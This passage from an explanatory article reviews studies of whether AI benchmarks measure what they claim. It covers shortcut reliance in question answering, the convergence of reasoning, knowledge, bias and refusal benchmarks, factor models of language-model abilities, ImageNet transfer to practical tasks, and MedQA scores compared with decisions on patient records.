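The designs in ImageNot also span about ten years of progress, so most of the differences between them are large. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on CIFAR-10, the two best swapped places, though the difference was within the margin of error. A ranking that holds for large improvements may be unreliable for the small ones between neighbors on a leaderboard.

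Many decisions depend on how well a model performs as well as how it ranks. A hospital choosing between two pneumonia detectors wants the better one, but it also needs to know how many cases that detector will miss. Salaudeen and Hardt distinguish ranking models from measuring how good they are, and their argument is about ranking.

### Different data with the same shortcut

A different dataset can still contain the old shortcut. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this for question-answering models trained on SQuAD. They studied five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each one, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and measured how much less accurate a model was on the second group. They then ranked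 the models by this difference and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on other question-answering datasets.

They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. SQuAD's own questions had a τ of 0.70, so the two rankings agreed on about 85 percent of pairs of models. For two of the other datasets, SearchQA and Natural Questions, τ was only 0.25 and 0.09. A τ of 0.09 means agreement on about 55 percent of pairs, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Someone who chose the best model on certain datasets could end up with one that relied 23 percent more on shortcuts.

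One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each dataset, and the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD did. If a shortcut also works on the new dataset, a model that uses it can score well there and appear to generalize.

The comparison somewhat favors SQuAD, because the researchers measured reliance on shortcuts with SQuAD's own questions. The questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons. But neither problem explains why some of the other datasets tracked shortcut use much better than others. TriviaQA, for instance, tracked it better than SQuAD did. A dataset from a different source is therefore not necessarily a good test, and researchers need to check whether the suspected shortcut still works on it.

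### Searching for unsuspected cues

All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right thing. Randomizing the room, rotation and angle does nothing about a cue in the lighting. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, partly automated the search for suspects in text datasets:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
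2. The program checks which patterns predict a label in one part of the data, then repeats the check in another part.
3. For each remaining pattern that a classifier seems to rely on, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A different language model checks the edits.
4. The program measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label that the pattern predicts.

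The last two steps separate cues that are only present in the data from cues that a classifier uses. On MultiNLI, the search rediscovered word overlap and negation with no prior information about them. Of the ten patterns it tested, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, used six. On film reviews and similar texts, the search found patterns that predicted the label, but the classifiers used none of them.

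When an example contains several patterns, the program usually removes them together, so the results don't always show which one mattered. Both classifiers are also small and old by current standards. The search covers only patterns that the language model proposes as short rules about the text, so it would miss artifacts that are harder to describe.

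## Tests that compare scores with other measures and outcomes

Researchers who don't suspect a particular artifact can still check a benchmark by comparing its scores with scores on other tests or with outcomes people care about for their own sake.

### Agreement and its sources

If two questionnaires both measure anxiety, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Psychologists call this agreement *convergent validity*. Scores on either questionnaire should agree less with scores on a vocabulary test, which is called *discriminant validity*. Both checks are necessary because test scores can agree for reasons unrelated to what the tests are meant to measure. For instance, some people tick "strongly agree" on almost any questionnaire, so questionnaires about unrelated traits can give similar results.

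Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Suppose researchers give many language models four tests: reasoning and knowledge, each in a multiple-choice and a free-response version. Suppose also that 60 percent of the variance in each test's scores comes from how well a model handles the test's format, 25 percent from a general ability that helps on every test, 10 percent from the construct being tested (reasoning or knowledge), and 5 percent from random error. If these sources are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the shares they have in common.

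| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Knowledge, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.95 | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.95 | | |
| Reasoning, free response | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.95 | |
| Knowledge, free response | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The diagonal shows how strongly each test correlates with a faithful replica of itself. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, take three questions from Campbell and Fiske's work, and the four tests do badly on all of them:

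1. Do tests of the same construct agree strongly, whatever the method? Here they correlate at only 0.35.
2. Do they agree more than tests of different constructs? The two multiple-choice tests measure different constructs and correlate at 0.85.
3. Do tests of different constructs agree more than expected when they share a method? Sharing a format raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.85.

Someone with only the two multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.85 and might conclude that reasoning and knowledge are almost the same ability.

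### Why a benchmark agrees with its replica

If the construct instead accounted for 60 percent of the variance and the format for 10 percent, these would be excellent tests.

| Pair of tests | Format 60%, construct 10% | Format 10%, construct 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A test and its replica | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same construct, different format | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Different construct, same format | 0.85 | 0.35 |
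| Different construct and format | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Test scores can reflect the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure, or the method used to measure it. A replica repeats both, so its scores agree with the original's equally well in either case. The nearly identical model rankings on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 therefore can't show whether the construct or the method produces them.

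The correlation with a replica still helps interpret the other correlations in the matrix. At 0.95, it rules out noise as the reason two reasoning tests correlate at only 0.35.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see how closely real scores agree. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure. Seventeen fell into four capability groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 into seven safety groups, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

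They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48, rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other. Desai and colleagues checked this using the answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

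P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers estimated both a single ability per model and a separate ability for each benchmark, then used each version to predict answers they had held back. If the two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. Using separate abilities raised AUC, the measure Zech and colleagues used for X-rays, by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

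The method can distinguish constructs that differ enough. Some benchmarks measure *over-refusal*, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, and models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on them. Pairing a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark gave an improvement of 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

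Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" may cover several properties that needn't occur together.

### Format and concept

Desai and colleagues used regression on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with an exact answer, and free response graded by a language model. Shared format had a weight of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they grouped the formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and that of concept fell to −0.058.

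These weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because format and concept overlap heavily in this group. A language model graded the answers on all but one of the refusal benchmarks and on none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Refusal benchmarks may therefore agree with each other because of the grading, the concept or both. The remaining refusal benchmark is multiple-choice, and its ranking of models resembled those of other multiple-choice tests. This is expected if format matters more than concept, but the result comes from only one benchmark.

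The bias benchmarks are closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, since several test for both gender and racial bias. If "gender bias" is a distinct property of models, two benchmarks' gender questions should rank models similarly. But rankings agreed more closely between the gender and race questions of one benchmark than between the gender questions of different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues also examined single benchmarks, including BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question isn't answerable. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report its accuracy, and recent commercial releases often include no other bias result. The researchers calculated

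average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks,

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. For BBQ accuracy the result was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so it agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. This comparison is partly a fact about the other bias benchmarks, which also agree poorly among themselves. Better reasoners might also really be less biased. But since a reasoning mistake and a stereotype can produce the same wrong answer, a rise in BBQ accuracy is poor evidence on its own that a model has become less biased.

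The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. Benchmark makers often describe their concepts vaguely, so two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because they define reasoning differently. Some valid measures also combine things that needn't correlate. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs. The results still held up when the researchers split the models into those released before and after October 2024.

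### Allowing for general ability

Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could explain much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge scores. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If larger models are better at everything, tests of two distinct abilities will rank them in nearly the same order. Similarly, arm length and leg length correlate almost perfectly among children aged two to twelve, because both grow with age.

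One remedy is to ask what a score adds once general ability is known. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, did this for translations of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test originally in English. They wanted to know whether translated MMLU scores could stand in for tests written in the local language. For 29 models, they first predicted local test scores from model size and a reading test in that language, then added the translated MMLU score:

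local score = a + b₁ log(size) + b₂ (reading) + b₃ (translated MMLU).

Seven such comparisons covered five Nordic and Baltic languages. MMLU clearly improved the prediction in four of the comparisons, gave fragile evidence of an improvement in two and made no significant difference in one.

Comparing only the rankings would have been misleading. Models ranked in much the same order on a Danish citizenship test as on translated MMLU, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82, but MMLU explained only an additional 0.9 percent of the variance in the Danish scores. For a set of Swedish entrance and professional exams, where τ was 0.89, it explained an additional 12.8 percent. MMLU explained no significant additional variance in scores on a test of facts about Sweden, but that was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so either its content or its format could be the reason. Even where MMLU clearly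 helped predict scores on another test, that doesn't prove the two tests measure the same construct, as Thellmann and colleagues point out.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

A *latent-factor model* tries to separate abilities from the quirks of individual tests. It treats a model's scores as

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of its test scores, f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, called factors, and e contains whatever is specific to each test. The matrix L contains the *loadings*, which state how strongly each score depends on each factor. If two tests measure mathematics and a third measures history, the mathematics tests should both have high loadings on one factor and the history test a lower one. This puts convergent and discriminant validity into one equation.

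*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions on subjects from logic to sarcasm. In the simplest version, one factor explained 72 percent of the variance shared by the tasks. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and suggested that it might be a general ability, like general intelligence in people. The new study argues that it mostly reflects model size. When size was included as a cause of the abilities, and the scores were rescaled to allow for an S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy, the dominant factor was replaced by three that explained 41, 36 and 14 percent.

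However, the study also fitted a version with the rescaled scores but without size, and its three main factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent. Rescaling alone therefore broke up the dominant factor, so the factor's disappearance isn't evidence that it represented size. A simpler calculation in the study better shows how much size matters. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but not most of it.

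The combined model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

There is a further reason for caution about the factors. For any invertible matrix R,

Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f),

so a different set of abilities with different loadings can fit the scores equally well. Researchers have to add a rule for choosing among these solutions, such as preferring loadings that are easy to interpret. More models wouldn't settle the choice. The data also came from a single format, since all 19 tasks were multiple choice. A skill at answering multiple-choice questions would raise every score and look like a general ability.

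Adding a replica of one task wouldn't help identify the abilities either, because it would have the same loadings and quirks as the original. In a factor model, those shared quirks could even look like a new ability that only the two copies measure.

### Theories of how abilities relate

Without a theory, it is hard to say what pattern of correlations a valid reasoning test should show. Cronbach and Meehl's answer in 1955 was that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a theory of how constructs relate to each other and to things people can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is the best basis for testing the abilities of language models, and describes four steps:

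1. State how the construct relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities.
2. Build benchmarks for the narrower tasks, and check each against other benchmarks of the same task and against outcomes.
3. Combine them into scores for the broader abilities, and see whether the correlations match the theory.
4. If they don't match, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory groups narrow skills, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities, such as reasoning, and groups the broad abilities under a general factor. It predicts that reasoning scores will rise with scores for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben also expects reasoning to be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

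Freiesleben compares this approach with two alternatives. The causal account of Borsboom and colleagues requires the construct to exist and to cause the differences in scores, which is hard to show for language models. Researchers have traced particular behaviors, such as recalling a fact about Paris or adding two numbers, to mechanisms inside the models, but they have not yet done so for anything as broad as reasoning. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane requires researchers to justify each conclusion they draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane thought that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so the inferential and nomological accounts are partly complementary.

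It is less clear that a theory of human abilities is the right starting point. Freiesleben defends starting there because people who hear that a model "reasons" will assume the same things about it as they would about a person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls borrowing such theories misguided, since people have no parameter counts and don't train on the internet. It also reports that Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort leaderboard tasks by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and didn't get an acceptable fit. That could mean the theory is wrong for language models, or that the tasks were poor measures of the abilities. Freiesleben acknowledges that correlations can't show which is at fault, and suggests doubting the benchmarks first because their makers have seldom validated them.

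The network also has to include predictions that could easily fail. When scores on nearly all tests rise together, as they did in BIG-Bench Hard, almost any prediction of a positive correlation will come true. A useful theory would have to predict how strong the correlation should be after allowing for general ability, or identify abilities that some kinds of training improve and others don't.

### What makes an outcome a fair comparison

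Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing a benchmark with an outcome instead of another test. *Criterion validity* is how well scores predict such an outcome, called the criterion. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that researchers have compared with clinicians' diagnoses and with later suicide attempts. The maintainers' decisions in METR's study served as a criterion for coding benchmarks.

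An outcome used to check a benchmark should be relevant to the claim people base on the score, leave room for a better model to do better, and not share the benchmark's quirks. Even a test that predicts an outcome can leave out part of what it claims to measure. In 1982, one researcher compared the Beck inventory with the nine official criteria for depression and found that the inventory covered six well, two partly, and agitation not at all.

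### ImageNet and six practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on other datasets. They took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57 to 83 percent, and trained each one further on six datasets that organizations had collected for practical purposes. They fitted a line to the results for networks above 70 percent on ImageNet. The table shows how much the fitted score on each task, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose with a ten-point rise in ImageNet accuracy.

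| Task | Gain for ten more ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The last result means little, because every network above 60 percent on ImageNet already got more than 98.5 percent of the satellite images right. Fang and colleagues looked for such ceilings by comparing their networks with the best entries in public competitions. For eye damage, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. They raised their scores by at least 0.03 with more training data, larger images and more varied versions of each picture. After these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896, which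 still left room to improve, but the larger ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

The link between ImageNet and melanoma results also depended on the metric. It was weak when the researchers measured AUC and stronger when they measured accuracy. But only 8.8 percent of the pictures showed melanoma, so a program that never reported melanoma would be right 91.2 percent of the time. AUC is the better metric here because such a program would score only 0.5.

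An earlier study had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12, like ImageNet, consisted of pictures from the web. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they shared a method with ImageNet. The same caution applies to ImageNot, where network designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, because its pictures also came from the web. For every practical task except the satellite images, a network's average score on the other practical tasks helped predict its score beyond what ImageNet accuracy could. The practical tasks therefore have something in common that ImageNet accuracy largely doesn't capture.

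These results are evidence against the broad claim that progress on ImageNet is progress in computer vision generally. They are much weaker evidence on whether ImageNet measures object recognition, because a task like grading eye damage doesn't require recognizing everyday objects. Of the six datasets, the wildlife photographs come closest to testing object recognition, and they showed the second-largest gain.

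### Medical exams and patient records

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, against records of medical practice. People often cite high MedQA scores as evidence that a model has medical knowledge. For each question, the researchers found ten patient records in which a doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the drug or diagnosis that was the right answer. They then asked seven models to make the corresponding decisions from the patients' notes.

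Llama 3 came sixth of the seven models on MedQA, with 54 percent, but first on the records, with 48 percent. GPT-4 got 71 percent on MedQA and 28 percent on the records. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, calculated from the published figures. With so few models, the true relation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The researchers also calculated α, a model's accuracy on the records whose matching exam question it had answered correctly. They found that α was not much higher than accuracy on all the records, and concluded that a right answer on the exam doesn't strongly predict a right decision in practice. But accuracy on all the records already includes the cases that α covers, which makes the difference look small. A more direct comparison is with β, the accuracy on records whose exam question the model got wrong.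 If m is the model's MedQA accuracy, then

accuracy on all records = mα + (1 − m)β.

Solving for β gives the last column of this table, which covers four of the models.

| Model | MedQA | All records | Records after a right exam answer (α) | Records after a wrong exam answer (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
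| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |

For all seven models, α exceeds β by 3 to 36 points. Some of this difference may come from conditions that are easy to recognize in any setting. Still, for most of the models, a correct exam answer usefully predicted that the model would handle similar patients better, even though total exam scores poorly predicted which model would do best.

The patient records are also an imperfect criterion. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which partly accounts for its score of 28 percent. A record that mentions the same drug as an exam question may not require the same knowledge. Exam questions list possible answers and leave out the irrelevant details that fill real notes. A lower score on the records could therefore come from missing knowledge, distraction or the lack of answer options. The scoring also treats the doctor's decision as correct,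 so a model would lose points for disagreeing with a doctor who made a mistake.

Alaa and colleagues suggest that clinicians help define when a patient's case resembles an exam question. They also propose that hospitals run such comparisons on their own records and publish only the results, so that researchers could compare benchmarks across many hospitals without seeing any patient's data. But the hospitals' results could agree closely and still be wrong if they all matched cases to questions in the same faulty way.
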